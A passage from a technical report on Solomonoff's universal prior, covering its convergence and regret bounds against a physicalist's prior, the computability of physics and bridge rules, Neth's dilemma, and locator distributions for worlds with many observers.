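M still dominates P\* if the physicalist forbids some bridges, as long as a program can approximate the remaining weights from below, but P\* can then fail to dominate M. Suppose the physicalist is certain that the lens is dirty, so that each bit is correct with probability 0.9. Then no beacon, however regular, can make the next bit more than 90% likely, and P\* gives a run of n 1s a probability of at most 0.9<sup>n</sup>. M's probability for the same run stays above some fixed positive number for every n, because a short program prints 1s for ever. After a thousand 1s, the physicalist's total loss is at least 152 bits and keeps growing with each further 1, while M's stays below a fixed limit. If the lens really is dirty, the physicalist's total loss is lower than M's by at most a fixed number of bits.

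Other restrictions can still leave P\* a universal prior. Allowing only one bridge, a perfect camera that writes 1 for each green flash and 0 for each red one, rules out the apricot with its simulated harbour. But the physical prior may still include harbours where a computer with unlimited memory and a supply of random bits controls the lamp. That computer can do the computation that the apricot's bridge did. If the physical prior gives positive weight to every program the computer might run, again with weights that a program can approximate from below, P\* is a universal prior.

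## What convergence guarantees and how long it can take

The claim that M's predictions converge to the physicalist's covers several results of different strength. Dominance limits M's regret on every file, whatever produced it. If the observations come from P, dominance also limits the expected error of M's forecasts and brings M into agreement with P about the distant future. We can't tell from any of these results when the errors will occur.

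### Regret on every file

Since M(x) is at least 2<sup>−K(P)</sup> P(x), M's total log loss exceeds the physicalist's by at most K(P) bits. If P gives probability 1 to a single file, such as the binary digits of π, the physicalist has no loss, so M's total loss is at most K(P) bits. M loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do that at most K(P) times. If the harbour and camera together take 150 bits to describe and involve no chance, M makes at most 150 such forecasts, however long the camera runs.

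No method could do much better. There are 2<sup>n</sup> files that start with n arbitrary bits and continue with 0s forever. Any method of guessing the next bit gets half of the first n bits wrong on average across these files, and each file can be described in about n bits, plus the bits needed to state n. Hutter concludes that for most P, a number of errors proportional to K(P) is unavoidable.

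A limit on regret doesn't guarantee that M's forecasts match P's. If each bit is a fair coin flip under P and the camera records only 1s, M's forecast for another 1 approaches certainty while P's stays at 1/2.

### Squared error when P is true

To get agreement, we have to assume that the observations come from P. Suppose also that the camera never stalls, so that P is a computable measure. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared difference between the two forecasts is then finite. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the bound as

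Σ<sub>t</sub> E[Σ<sub>b</sub> (M(b | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>) − P(b | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>))<sup>2</sup>] ≤ K(P) ln 2,

where x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the file before second t, b runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over files drawn from P.

The proof compares squared error with log loss. No forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. M's expected extra loss relative to them in any second, measured with natural logarithms, is at least as large as its squared error. For example, if P gives 0.5 to each symbol and M gives 0.6 and 0.4, the expected extra loss is about 0.0204 and the squared error is 0.02. The expected extra losses over all seconds add up to M's expected regret, which is at most K(P) bits, or K(P) ln 2 in natural units.

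If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite expected value, the sum is finite with probability 1, so its terms shrink to 0. This proves the last step of the dominance argument, that M's forecasts converge to P's with probability 1.

If K(P) is 150 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 104. A forecast that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 10,400. Large overruns are unlikely. Hutter bounds a closely related measure of error, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total for that measure exceeds K(P) ln 2 by 20 or more is at most e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

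### Agreement about the distant future

Forecasters can come to agree about the next symbol and still disagree about the long run. Suppose P is a fair coin and another forecaster gives a 1 the probability 1/2 + 1/(4√t) in second t. After 10,000 seconds their probabilities differ by only 0.0025. But over a future stretch much longer than the past, the second forecaster expects the number of 1s to be about one standard deviation above the fair coin's average, so it gives "more 1s than 0s" a probability of about 84%, compared with about 50% for the fair coin. M can't make errors of this kind, because their squares would add up to infinity.

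David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. Suppose every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under M, as dominance guarantees. Then, with P-probability 1, the largest disagreement between P and M about any future event shrinks to 0.

For M and P, the proof follows the ratio M(x)/P(x) as the file grows. If P is true, the ratio's expected value after the next symbol is

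(M(x0) + M(x1)) / P(x),

which is at most M(x)/P(x). A non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value settles down to a finite limit with probability 1. Dominance keeps this limit at 2<sup>−K(P)</sup> or more. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, M and P must give nearly the same probability to whatever continuation occurs, over any length of time. So M seriously underrates only continuations that P considers very unlikely. M's probabilities add up to at most 1, so its total overestimate can't be larger than its total underestimate, and that is small too.

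The phrase "with P-probability 1" can also be read without assuming that P is true. Sterkenburg mentions this reading, on which the physicalist is certain in advance that M's predictions will come to match P's. Someone who is sure that the beacon shines steadily and someone who is sure that it alternates will both be certain that M will match their own predictions, although at least one of them will turn out to be wrong once the camera records the beacon. Sterkenburg finds this reading harder to make sense of when the mixture is only a semimeasure, as M is.

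### Files on which M never settles

An event of probability 0 can still happen, so M need not converge to P on every file that P allows. The run of 1s from a fair coin is one exception, though M departs from P for a good reason in that case. We might hope that M converges at least on all files that look typical of P. Martin-Löf randomness defines a file as typical, or random, for P if M(x) never exceeds P(x) by more than some constant factor, however long the file grows.

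Even this doesn't guarantee convergence. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves that for some universal prior and some computable P, there is a P-random file on which the forecasts do not converge. This can happen even when regret is bounded. Suppose P is a fair coin, and the probability M gives the symbol that occurs alternates each second between 0.6 and 5/12. Since 0.6 × 5/12 = 1/4, M's loss over every two seconds is 2 bits, the same as the coin's. M's regret therefore stays within a narrow range, while its forecasts move above and below 1/2 forever. The physicalist is certain that no file on which the forecasts fail to converge will turn up, because together these files have P-probability 0.

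### No date for the last error

After a long enough run of 1s, M gives another 1 a high probability. If the beacon then goes dark for good, M makes a bad forecast, and this can happen arbitrarily late.

Suppose a computer in the harbour runs a program of k bits and switches the beacon off when the program halts. Describing this harbour takes only a constant number of bits more than k. But the longest time a k-bit program can run before halting grows faster than any computable function of k. If a computable function bounded that time, we could find out whether any given program halts by running it for that long, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. So no computable function of K(P) gives a date after which M makes no more bad forecasts.

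For narrower classes of hypotheses, we can say how accurate our predictions are likely to be after a given number of observations. If we know that the bits are independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, our estimate of the bias is typically off by about 0.005 after 10,000 flips and about 0.0005 after a million. Chernov and colleagues point out that M covers too many possibilities to allow useful statements of this kind about particular times.

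After any past, M also gives each possible n-th symbol a probability of at least a constant times 2<sup>−K(n)</sup>, so it never rules one out completely. Hutter proves this with a program that imitates whatever produced the past, prints the chosen symbol at position n and halts. The program only has to specify n in addition. After a long run of 1s, a 0 is therefore more probable at a position with a short description, such as 2<sup>20</sup>, than at a typical position nearby. Hutter calls such positions magic numbers and compares them to 1 January 2000, when people expected software to fail. Nothing unusual happens on most such dates. The probabilities M gives to a 0 after each possible run of 1s have a finite sum, so few of them can be high.

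### Two universal priors at the same moment

Two universal priors can make nearly opposite predictions after any fixed amount of data. Suppose x is any string of a million bits. Prior A gives 1% of its weight to M and 99% to the file that starts with x and continues with 1s forever. Prior B does the same, except that its file continues with 0s. Both are universal, since each gives every string at least a hundredth of the probability that M does. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is at least 0.99 under A and at most 0.01 under B.

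We chose the priors in this example with x in mind. If we fix A and B first and the observations then come from a computable P, both converge to P with probability 1, and so to each other. Their average log losses per symbol also approach each other on every file. But Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of universal priors, there are some files on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

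### A regret budget for known physics

For real physics, Hutter's rule-of-thumb guess is that ten pages of code, about 20,000 bytes, would be enough for a very slow simulation of gravity and the standard model of particle physics. The shortest possible program might be a tenth as long. To locate an observer, he numbers all the stars that have ever existed, perhaps 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, by date of creation, which takes 75 bits. Picking out one of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out a person takes another 33.

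| | 20,000-byte physics | 2,000-byte physics |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the physics | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Bits for star, planet and person | 111 | 111 |
| Limit on M's regret, in bits | 160,111 | 16,111 |
| Limit on total expected squared error | about 111,000 | about 11,200 |
| Limit on expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 | about 11.1 million | about 1.1 million |

The table leaves out the constant for joining the programs and most of the bridge rule. The 111 bits are only an address in a list of stars, planets and people. The bridge rule also needs a program that recognises stars and people in a world of particles and turns the signals in one person's nerves into symbols. Hutter leaves the observer's powers of perception out of this estimate.

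The regret limit caps how many more bits M can lose than the physicalist in total, but not how quickly M loses them. M would reach the limit of 160,111 bits in less than two days if it lost one bit more than the physicalist every second, and in 160,111 years if it lost one more every year. M could also lose nearly all of them at once, on a single event to which it assigned a probability of 2<sup>−160,000</sup> and the physicalist assigned 1. While the two forecasts agree, M's regret doesn't change, however long that lasts.

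How fast M learns depends on how much the observations reveal about P. Chernov and colleagues prove that after n symbols x, the remaining expected squared error is at most

(K(P | x) + K(n)) ln 2,

plus a constant. K(P | x) is the length of the shortest description of P for someone who already has x. In their example, each symbol is a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour, and the same picture appears every time. If the picture is random noise, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. But after the first picture, "the same again" is a complete description of P, and the new bound falls to a constant.

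The budget is also relative to a physicalist who knows the laws and their own address from the start, whereas real physicists had to learn both. If the physicalist instead starts with computable weights over many laws and bridges, M's budget is the length of a description of that whole weighting scheme, which may be far less than 16,000 bits.

### A million coin flips

The post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* describes a puzzle about how large the constant can be in practice. An observer flips a quantum coin a million times and gets random-looking results. The Born rule, which gives the probabilities in quantum mechanics, makes every sequence of 1,000 further flips equally likely. But the observer has already seen the complex part of the file, so the post argues that M should now favour simple continuations such as 1,000 heads. Since dominance keeps M within a constant factor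 of the fair coin, we should be able to detect that factor by experiment, but nobody has.

M gives each finite sequence the probability that a universal computer reading random bits produces output that starts with it. A short program can copy all further input to the output, so it needs the million flips as input to print them. A program that prints the same flips and then only heads needs the same million bits, plus K(n) bits to specify where to stop copying, or about 30 for a typical n near a million. So if no shorter program prints the flips, the second program has about 2<sup>−30</sup> times the weight of the copying program.

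M therefore gives 1,000 heads a probability of about one in a billion, whereas the Born rule gives 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The post is right that M overestimates the probability of this run, by a factor of about 10<sup>292</sup>. But it is wrong to say that M stays within a constant factor of the fair coin, because dominance limits only how far M can underestimate a string's probability.

The factor is large but almost impossible to detect. If we ignore all other rivals, M takes only about a billionth of the probability away from ordinary continuations, and its extra loss on them is about a billionth of a bit. The difference becomes visible only if the coin lands heads many times in a row. After 30 heads, M gives the fair coin and the rival equal probability, and its forecast for another head is 0.75. After 40, the forecast is above 0.999. A fair coin produces 30 heads in a row from a given starting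 point about once in a billion attempts.

The 30 bits depend on n, and some very large numbers have much shorter descriptions. Near those numbers, M might give a switch to heads a higher probability. Solomonoff's bound limits how often this happens. If a fair coin takes 10 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most about 6.9. Each forecast of 0.9 or more for heads adds at least 0.32, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 22, even over an unlimited number of flips.

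In a companion thread, *born rule or universal prior*, the poster first assumed that encoding a switch takes a small constant number of bits. A commenter replied that the program must also specify how long the random part lasts, which takes up to about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. The poster later suggested that if we searched real coin flips for patterns and found none, this would be evidence against the universal prior. But a forecaster who moves from M towards the fair coin ends up with a mixture of the two, which is also a universal prior. The poster eventually withdrew the argument and marked the post as wrong, crediting a comment by Wei Dai. The poster had mistakenly pictured M as a mixture of deterministic programs that each print an infinite string.

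### Slow learners and costly errors

One of Kosoy and Appel's objections is to the size of the constant. They expect the bridge to take more bits than the laws of physics, though they give no figure. If the bridge took as many bits as Hutter's larger guess for the physics, the budget would double to about 320,000 bits. That is still finite, so this objection alone is weak.

They have a stronger point about learners that could actually run, which may need far more data than the number of bits suggests. These learners also need more computation, because they have to test more hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel's example is a game in which an agent must enter a password of n binary digits. The right password earns a reward, and after a wrong one the agent gets no reward but can try again. Describing the password takes n bits, but finding it takes on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> tries. With 20 digits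 and no repeated guesses, the average is about 524,000 tries.

Suppose a forecaster of the same game knows the rules and considers all the passwords equally likely. The first success is then equally likely to come on any of the 2<sup>20</sup> tries, so the forecaster's total log loss is exactly 20 bits, whichever try succeeds. Most replies are "wrong", and the forecaster predicts them very well, but the agent may still have no reward after half a million tries.

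Kosoy and Appel also warn that wrong predictions can be rare and still important. Suppose a false hypothesis is 500 bits shorter than the true one and makes the same predictions until a certain night, when it predicts a lit beacon and the true one predicts a dark beacon. Nothing in the file before that night can change the odds between them. If we ignore all other hypotheses, M gives odds of 2<sup>500</sup> to 1 that the beacon will be lit. When it stays dark, M loses about 500 bits, which is within its budget, and doesn't repeat the mistake, but a captain who relied on the forecast might already have lost the ship.

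Hutter has a theorem about decisions based on M, and it shows the same weakness. Suppose each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1 and has no effect on later observations. If L<sub>M</sub> and L<sub>P</sub> are the total expected losses from acting on M and on the true P, then

√L<sub>M</sub> ≤ √L<sub>P</sub> + √(2 K(P) ln 2).

If K(P) is 150 bits and the physicalist never loses anything, L<sub>M</sub> is at most about 208, where 1 is the loss from the worst possible outcome of one decision. This guarantee is useful if the worst outcome is a wasted photograph, but not if it is a shipwreck, because the limit would then allow losses equal to about 208 shipwrecks.

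A defender of the dominance argument can accept all these examples. The password game is slow because the agent has to find an action that works, whereas the regret bound applies to prediction. The theorem doesn't involve running time or the stakes of a forecast. If someone finds a computable way to locate the observer in fewer bits, M's mixture already includes the resulting distribution, and the regret bound shrinks accordingly.

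This reply saves the theorem, since none of the examples produces a file on which M's regret exceeds K(P) bits. But the theorem still isn't a good guide to choosing a method that has to run on a real computer, learn from limited data or avoid even one disastrous error, so Kosoy and Appel's objection stands for those purposes. Their objection doesn't show that reasoning about physical worlds would work better, though. A physicalist with limited computation also has to find the right bridge, and if their prior favours short descriptions, they too will initially favour the false hypothesis that is 500 bits shorter. When Kosoy and Appel presented their alternative in 2021, they had not yet proved better regret bounds for it.

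## The assumption that physics and the bridge are computable

The dominance argument assumes that programs can calculate the physical prior Q and the bridge rule S. It uses this assumption only to show that a program can calculate P(y) to any desired precision for every finite string y. If that holds, M dominates P, no matter what else in the world is uncomputable.

For example, suppose a wall behind the camera has a list written on it of every computer program and whether it ever halts. No program can produce this list, so Q is uncomputable. But the camera faces the sea, so the list never affects the file, and P can be as simple as it was without the wall.

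M can dominate even an uncomputable P. Suppose the first bit is 1 with some uncomputable probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and the beacon follows a computable law from then on. If we replace the uncomputable probability with 1/2, we get a computable distribution, and P gives any sequence at most 1.5 times the probability that this distribution gives it. M's regret against P is therefore at most 0.6 bits more than the upper bound on its regret against the computable distribution.

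### Uncomputable properties of infinite systems

Some well-known uncomputable quantities in physics belong to infinitely large systems, so they never appear in a finite record. The *spectral gap* of a material is the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the next one up. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no program can take the rules by which neighbouring atoms interact on an infinite square lattice and decide in every case whether there is a gap. The proof constructs one lattice for each input to a universal computer, with a gap of at least 1 if the computer halts on that input and no gap if it runs forever.

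A camera can film only finite samples, and a program can calculate the gap of any finite sample. Suppose an instrument in the harbour measures larger and larger samples and displays each result. Cubitt and colleagues show that the samples can look gapless up to some size and then suddenly have a gap of 1, and that no program can work out this size in general. But each reading is still computable, so P is too, and M's regret stays below a fixed limit.

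Measurements on an infinite system can also have computable probabilities if they take place after a finite time. In a chain of atoms that act only on their neighbours, influences spread at a limited speed, apart from exponentially small effects that arrive sooner. We can therefore predict a measurement on one atom after t seconds by simulating only the atoms within a distance slightly greater than that speed times t. *Observations Outside the Light-Cone* (2008) estimates that simulating l two-state atoms on each side takes around l × 2<sup>2l</sup> steps, or about 200 million for l = 12. Simulating more atoms gives a more accurate answer. According to *Lieb-Robinson bounds and the simulation of time evolution of local observables* (2013), such speed limits hold on infinite lattices if each site has finitely many basic states, but can fail if sites have infinitely many.

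The simulation also needs a starting state that a program can describe, such as "every atom points up". Starting the chain in its ground state can be a problem. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of infinite chains with simple, computable interactions. A program can produce tighter and tighter bounds on the ground-state probabilities for a measurement at a single site, but no program can determine in general how long it takes to reach a given accuracy. A physicalist who spreads probability over the whole family and assumes each chain starts in its ground state could therefore have an uncomputable P.

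Whether the real world is computable is an open question. Lloyd (2013) says in *Uncomputability and physical law* that discrete approximations seem adequate wherever the known laws apply. They break down in places such as the centres of black holes, where the laws themselves probably fail. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), there is no theoretical or empirical reason to think that physics lets us solve uncomputable problems.

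Quantum theory alone does not guarantee that physics is computable. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011) follows Robin Gandy's approach, which adds the assumptions that information travels at a limited speed and that a finite region holds a finite amount of it. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out that the second assumption must also restrict the constants in physical laws, because a single number with endless digits can hold infinite information.

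### Coding a continuous world

In a continuous world, positions and times are real numbers, which can't all be listed. Hutter argues that a string of bits can still describe such a world exactly. His example is an infinite space-time occupied by tiny balls. We list all the points whose coordinates are fractions and write a 1 for each point inside a ball and a 0 for each point outside. The listed points come as close as we like to every point in space-time, so the string determines where the balls are.

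This shows that a string can describe the world, but not that a program can print the string. Suppose ball n has a radius of 1 + 2<sup>−t</sup> centimetres if program n halts after t steps, and exactly 1 centimetre if it never halts. We can calculate any of these radii to within 2<sup>−k</sup> by running the program for k steps. But a point exactly 1 centimetre from the centre is inside the ball if and only if the program halts. We could therefore use Hutter's string to solve the halting problem, so the string is uncomputable even though every radius is computable. A string that instead listed closer and closer approximations to each radius would be computable.

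Hutter also cites a theorem of logic which implies that standard set theory, and with it every physical theory so far, has a countable model. This doesn't show that physics is computable, because something countable can still be uncomputable. For example, the answers to the halting problem form a countable list that no program can print.

The laws of motion can also introduce uncomputability. *Goedel and Physics* describes a result by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that the ordinary wave equation can have uncomputable outcomes if the initial data are not very smooth. A good coding of the initial state therefore isn't enough to make P computable.

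### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Suppose the beacon is lit with probability θ each second, independently of the past, and that θ is an uncomputable number close to 0.3. The physicalist knows θ exactly. M's mixture contains no coin with bias θ, but it contains Laplace's rule, which estimates θ from the file.

Laplace's rule gives each possible number of 1s in n seconds the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and divides it equally among the strings with that many 1s. The physicalist also gives equal probabilities to strings with the same number of 1s. For a string x with n<sub>1</sub> 1s, the ratio of the physicalist's probability to that of Laplace's rule is therefore

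(n + 1) × B(n<sub>1</sub>),

where B(n<sub>1</sub>) is the physicalist's probability of getting exactly n<sub>1</sub> 1s. For large n, B is at most about 1/√(2πnθ(1 − θ)). After a million seconds this is about 0.00087, so the ratio is at most about 870 and Laplace's rule has a regret of at most 9.8 bits. M's regret can exceed this only by the number of bits needed to describe Laplace's rule.

In general, the limit is half the base-2 logarithm of n, plus a constant, so M's average regret per second shrinks to 0. Hutter gives the same figure for any parameter on which the predictions depend smoothly. After n observations we need to know such a parameter only to within about 1/√n, which takes about ½ log<sub>2</sub> n bits. He counts about 20 unexplained parameters in the standard model of particle physics. If all of them were uncomputable, they would add about 300 bits to M's regret after a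 billion observations, apart from a constant. That is small compared with 16,000 bits, the smaller of the estimates for physics above.

M's forecasts still converge to θ for almost every bias. If θ is first drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the resulting P is Laplace's rule, which is computable. M therefore converges to Laplace's rule with probability 1, and Laplace's rule converges to θ, so the biases for which M's forecasts don't converge to θ together have probability 0.

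M's probabilities for the distant future can still differ from the physicalist's. The physicalist is certain that the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly θ. M can give positive probability to only countably many exact frequencies, so for most values of θ it gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly θ.

### A display of which programs halt

Suppose we number all programs, and the beacon is lit in second i if program i halts and dark if it runs forever. The physicalist knows the whole sequence and has no loss. No program can print the sequence, but M still predicts it well.

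Suppose we know that exactly three of the first eight programs halt. We can run all eight side by side until three have halted, and then we know the other five never will. The same method works for the first 2<sup>20</sup> programs, a little over a million. The number of them that halt takes 21 bits to write down, and a program that contains this number can print the whole display for that stretch.

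M's mixture includes that program, so M's total loss in the first million seconds is at most about 21 bits, plus a constant and a few bits to specify the length of the stretch. Each time the stretch doubles, this bound rises by about one bit. The total loss grows without limit, because otherwise the sequence would be computable, but the average loss per second approaches 0.

### A display of Chaitin's number

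Gregory Chaitin's *halting probability*, Ω, is the probability that a self-delimiting program halts if its bits come from coin tosses. Suppose the beacon displays the binary digits of Ω, one per second. A physicalist whose prior gives probability 1 to this sequence has zero loss.

The first n digits of Ω have a *K* of at least n minus a constant, so M can't compress them. M's total loss after n seconds is within a constant of n bits, and it can't be much higher because the mixture includes a fair coin. M therefore does about as badly as assigning every digit a probability of 1/2, and its regret grows by about one bit per second forever.

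Ω contains the same kind of information as the display of halting programs, in a much denser form. If we know its first n digits, we can run all programs side by side and add up 2<sup>−length</sup> for each one that halts. Once the total reaches the number formed by those n digits, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2<sup>−n</sup> and push the total above Ω. Twenty digits, shown in twenty seconds, are therefore enough to determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt. The other display would need a second for each of these programs, and there may be as many as a million.

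The table compares the three beacons, leaving out constants and the few bits that specify the length of the stretch.

| What the file records | M's regret after a million seconds | M's regret after a trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| flips of a coin with an uncomputable bias near 0.3 | at most 10 bits | at most 20 bits |
| which programs halt | at most 21 bits | at most 41 bits |
| the digits of Ω | about a million bits | about a trillion bits |

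A computable P is therefore enough for M to keep up with the physicalist, but it isn't necessary. Without it, M may lose a few extra bits or fail to learn anything, depending on how quickly uncomputable information enters the file. Even Ω adds little to M's loss if it enters slowly. *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem* considers a quantum bit that evolves with Ω as its parameter. If the bit starts as 0, a measurement gives 1 with probability sin<sup>2</sup> Ω. Repeating the trial n times is like flipping a coin with an uncomputable bias n times, and M loses only about ½ log<sub>2</sub> n extra bits.

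Chaotic motion can let a sensor record the digits quickly. Suppose a position x between 0 and 1 loses its first binary digit every second, so that 0.1011… becomes 0.011…, and a sensor writes 1 whenever x is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The file then lists the digits of the starting position. If that position is Ω and the physicalist knows it, M fails as before. But if the physicalist considers all starting positions equally likely, P is the fair-coin distribution and M has no difficulty. An uncomputable starting position puts M at a disadvantage only if the physicalist's prior favours that position.

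### Sensors with sharp thresholds

A bridge rule can make P uncomputable even if the physics is computable. Suppose a sensor measures the balls in the continuous world above and writes 1 for each radius greater than 1 centimetre. A program can calculate every radius to any precision, but no program can calculate the sensor's whole file, because the file shows which programs halt.

The difficulty arises because some radii are exactly at the threshold, 1. A program can approximate such a radius ever more closely, but it can never determine whether the true value is slightly above 1. If the radius instead has a smooth, computable distribution, it equals 1 with probability 0. The program then fails only on a set of probability 0, so the theorem on computable maps from Galatolo and colleagues applies.

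Noise in the sensor also solves the problem. Suppose each measurement has a random error spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 centimetres. A ball of exactly 1 centimetre then produces a 1 with probability 1/2. If a program halts after 20 steps, its ball produces a 1 with probability 0.50005. The longer a program runs before halting, the closer this probability is to 1/2, so we can calculate it accurately without knowing whether the program ever halts. Real sensors are noisy, so sharp thresholds are a weak objection to the dominance argument in practice.

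### Vague locators

Vague locators are harder to handle. We could write a program that finds "the camera on the north wall" in a physical description of the harbour, but nobody knows how to write one that finds "the first conscious being to see the beacon", because we have no agreed definition of consciousness that a program could apply.

A physicalist might respond by listing 1,000 precise definitions and giving them equal weight. If a program can apply each definition, the resulting P is computable and M dominates it. The physicalist loses at most 10 bits compared with someone who knows the right definition. If the physicalist can't say which definitions are possible or how likely each one is, there is no P, so there is no forecast for M to match.

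Hutter says that his scheme avoids the problem of what counts as an observer, because it allows any location in any world, "living or dead". The observations so far then determine which locations remain possible. This works for a prior over all observer programs. But a physicalist who thinks only conscious beings can observe has to add a test for consciousness, which Hutter's scheme doesn't supply. Schmidhuber leaves a similar gap by using a function that equals 1 if a world contains a particular observer and 0 otherwise, without explaining how to calculate it.

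Some precise tests are also uncomputable. Suppose a being counts as conscious only if the program its brain runs would respond in a certain way to every possible input. By Rice's theorem, which *Goedel and Physics* mentions, no program can decide a non-trivial question of this kind for all programs. A test based only on what the being does in its first hour can avoid this problem.

### Competing only with computable forecasters

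A defender of M can drop the assumption that the world is computable and assume only that forecasters are. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. If a physicalist computes forecasts with a program, M's mixture includes those forecasts, so M's regret against the physicalist stays below a fixed limit on every file, whether or not the world is computable.

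Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that we can't prove induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method can.

In the harbour that displays Ω, no computable forecaster does better than M by more than a constant. Someone who correctly believes that the beacon shows Ω and has worked out its first 50 digits can save 50 bits, but must guess the rest like everyone else.

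M can also use uncomputable information once it is in the file. If a second beacon repeats each digit of Ω an hour after the first, a short program can copy the earlier digits, and M learns to predict the second beacon. The guarantee can fail if the forecaster consults an uncomputable device whose readings never enter the file.

Sterkenburg objects that M is not computable. M isn't a possible method if only computable methods count as possible, but if uncomputable methods count too, some of them beat M. One of these is the method of the physicalist who knows Ω, which is no harder to compute than M. A program can estimate any digit of Ω by running more and more programs, and its estimate eventually settles on the right answer, although we can't tell when. M's forecasts are also computable only in this weak sense.

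A larger mixture would fix this particular failure. Schmidhuber describes machines that may revise their output, as long as the new output never comes earlier in alphabetical order. Such a machine can print increasingly close lower bounds on Ω, so a universal prior based on these machines would learn the digits. But he also shows that these machines cannot compress some sequences that have short programs on still more flexible machines. Sterkenburg adds that Putnam's diagonal argument applies again at each higher level of uncomputability.

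### Neth's dilemma

In practice, we could use only a computable approximation to M, and Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this undermines a common defence of universal priors. When critics point out that M depends on the choice of programming language, defenders reply that all universal priors converge with enough data. When critics point out that M is uncomputable, defenders reply that we can approximate it. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

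Every computable probability distribution gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different sequences. For example, suppose forecaster A models a beacon as a fair coin, while forecaster B gives half its weight to the coin and half to the beacon staying dark forever. After ten dark observations, B gives "dark forever" a probability of about 0.999, while A still gives it 0. If the beacon does stay dark forever, which B initially gave a probability of 1/2, their disagreement about this event approaches 1, the largest possible value.

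We could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events. Neth replies that the approximations would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and universal priors were supposed to avoid such assumptions.

The dominance argument has the same problem. For any computable approximation to M, one can design a harbour in which a physicalist who knows the laws outperforms that approximation by an unbounded margin.

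One reply is that the approximation is only a tool for calculating forecasts, and that M remains the forecaster's real prior. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could adopt M as a prior. But he doubts anyone could, since it seems plausible that a person or machine can represent and act on only a computable prior.

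## The assumption of a single observer

Suppose the physics and the bridge are computable, but the world contains two cameras. Camera A films a dark beacon in one harbour and writes 0. Camera B films a lit beacon in another harbour and writes 1. The physicalist is certain of all this, so Q gives probability 1 to a single world. But Q does not determine the probability that the file begins with 0, because there are two files.

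We could instead assign each string the probability that the world contains a file beginning with it. The world contains a file that begins with 0 and another that begins with 1, so both strings would get probability 1. No distribution over observation sequences can assign these probabilities, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to at most 1.

### Locator distributions

The physicalist needs a locator, such as "the camera in the first harbour". A physicalist who doesn't know which camera is meant needs a probability distribution over locators. Let λ(a|u) be the probability that the observer is at address a in world u, and let S(o|u,a) be the probability that an observer there sees o. The induced distribution is then

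P(o) = Σ<sub>u</sub> Q(u) Σ<sub>a</sub> λ(a|u) S(o|u,a).

P(0) is 1/2 if λ gives each camera probability 1/2, and 0.9 if λ gives camera A probability 0.9. The address works like one more fact about the world, so the earlier proof applies to pairs of a world and an address. If a program can calculate λ, then M dominates P, and M's regret is at most K(Q) + K(λ) + K(S) plus a constant.

A physicalist who knows the address a can do better than one who has only λ, but by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/λ(a)) bits. If λ gives equal weight to 7 billion people, the bound is about 33 bits, which is the number Hutter needs to single out a person.

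If there are infinitely many cameras, they can't all have equal weight, because any positive weight added infinitely many times gives infinity. The physicalist could give the n-th camera from some landmark the weight 1/(n(n + 1)), or use the fraction of cameras in larger and larger regions that record each string. The second method also gives a distribution over sequences if the fractions converge, and M dominates it if a program can compute their limits.

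### Testing the locator along with the physics

Cosmologists face this problem because a large enough universe probably contains many exact copies of everything humanity has ever recorded. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, point out that a theory of such a universe predicts what the universe contains but not which copy is us. They add a *xerographic distribution*, ξ, which gives the probability that each copy is us. In this report's terms, ξ is a locator distribution.

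Srednicki and Hartle treat ξ as an assumption rather than a consequence of quantum theory, and they test a theory and a choice of ξ as a pair. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) notes that they also assume the two are independent, so the prior for a pair is the prior for the theory times the prior for ξ. If a program can approximate these priors from below and each pair induces a computable distribution, M dominates the resulting mixture.

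Their example is a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue throughout. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each with a 10% chance of containing an observer. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in another 100 are red and 900 are blue. We see that our cycle is red.

Both theories make it more than 99.99% likely that some observer sees red, so that fact alone doesn't favour either. If ξ makes us equally likely to be any observer, seeing red has a probability of almost 1 under the all-red theory and about 0.1 under the other, so the observation favours the all-red theory by ten to one. If ξ covers only the observers who see red, the observation favours neither theory.

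This second choice of ξ is a problem for the dominance argument. Observers in blue cycles could follow the same rule and restrict ξ to those who see blue. Under the mixed theory, red and blue would then each have a probability of almost 1, so the probabilities would again add up to nearly 2. The physicalist's view reduces to a sequence prior only if ξ is fixed before anyone makes an observation.

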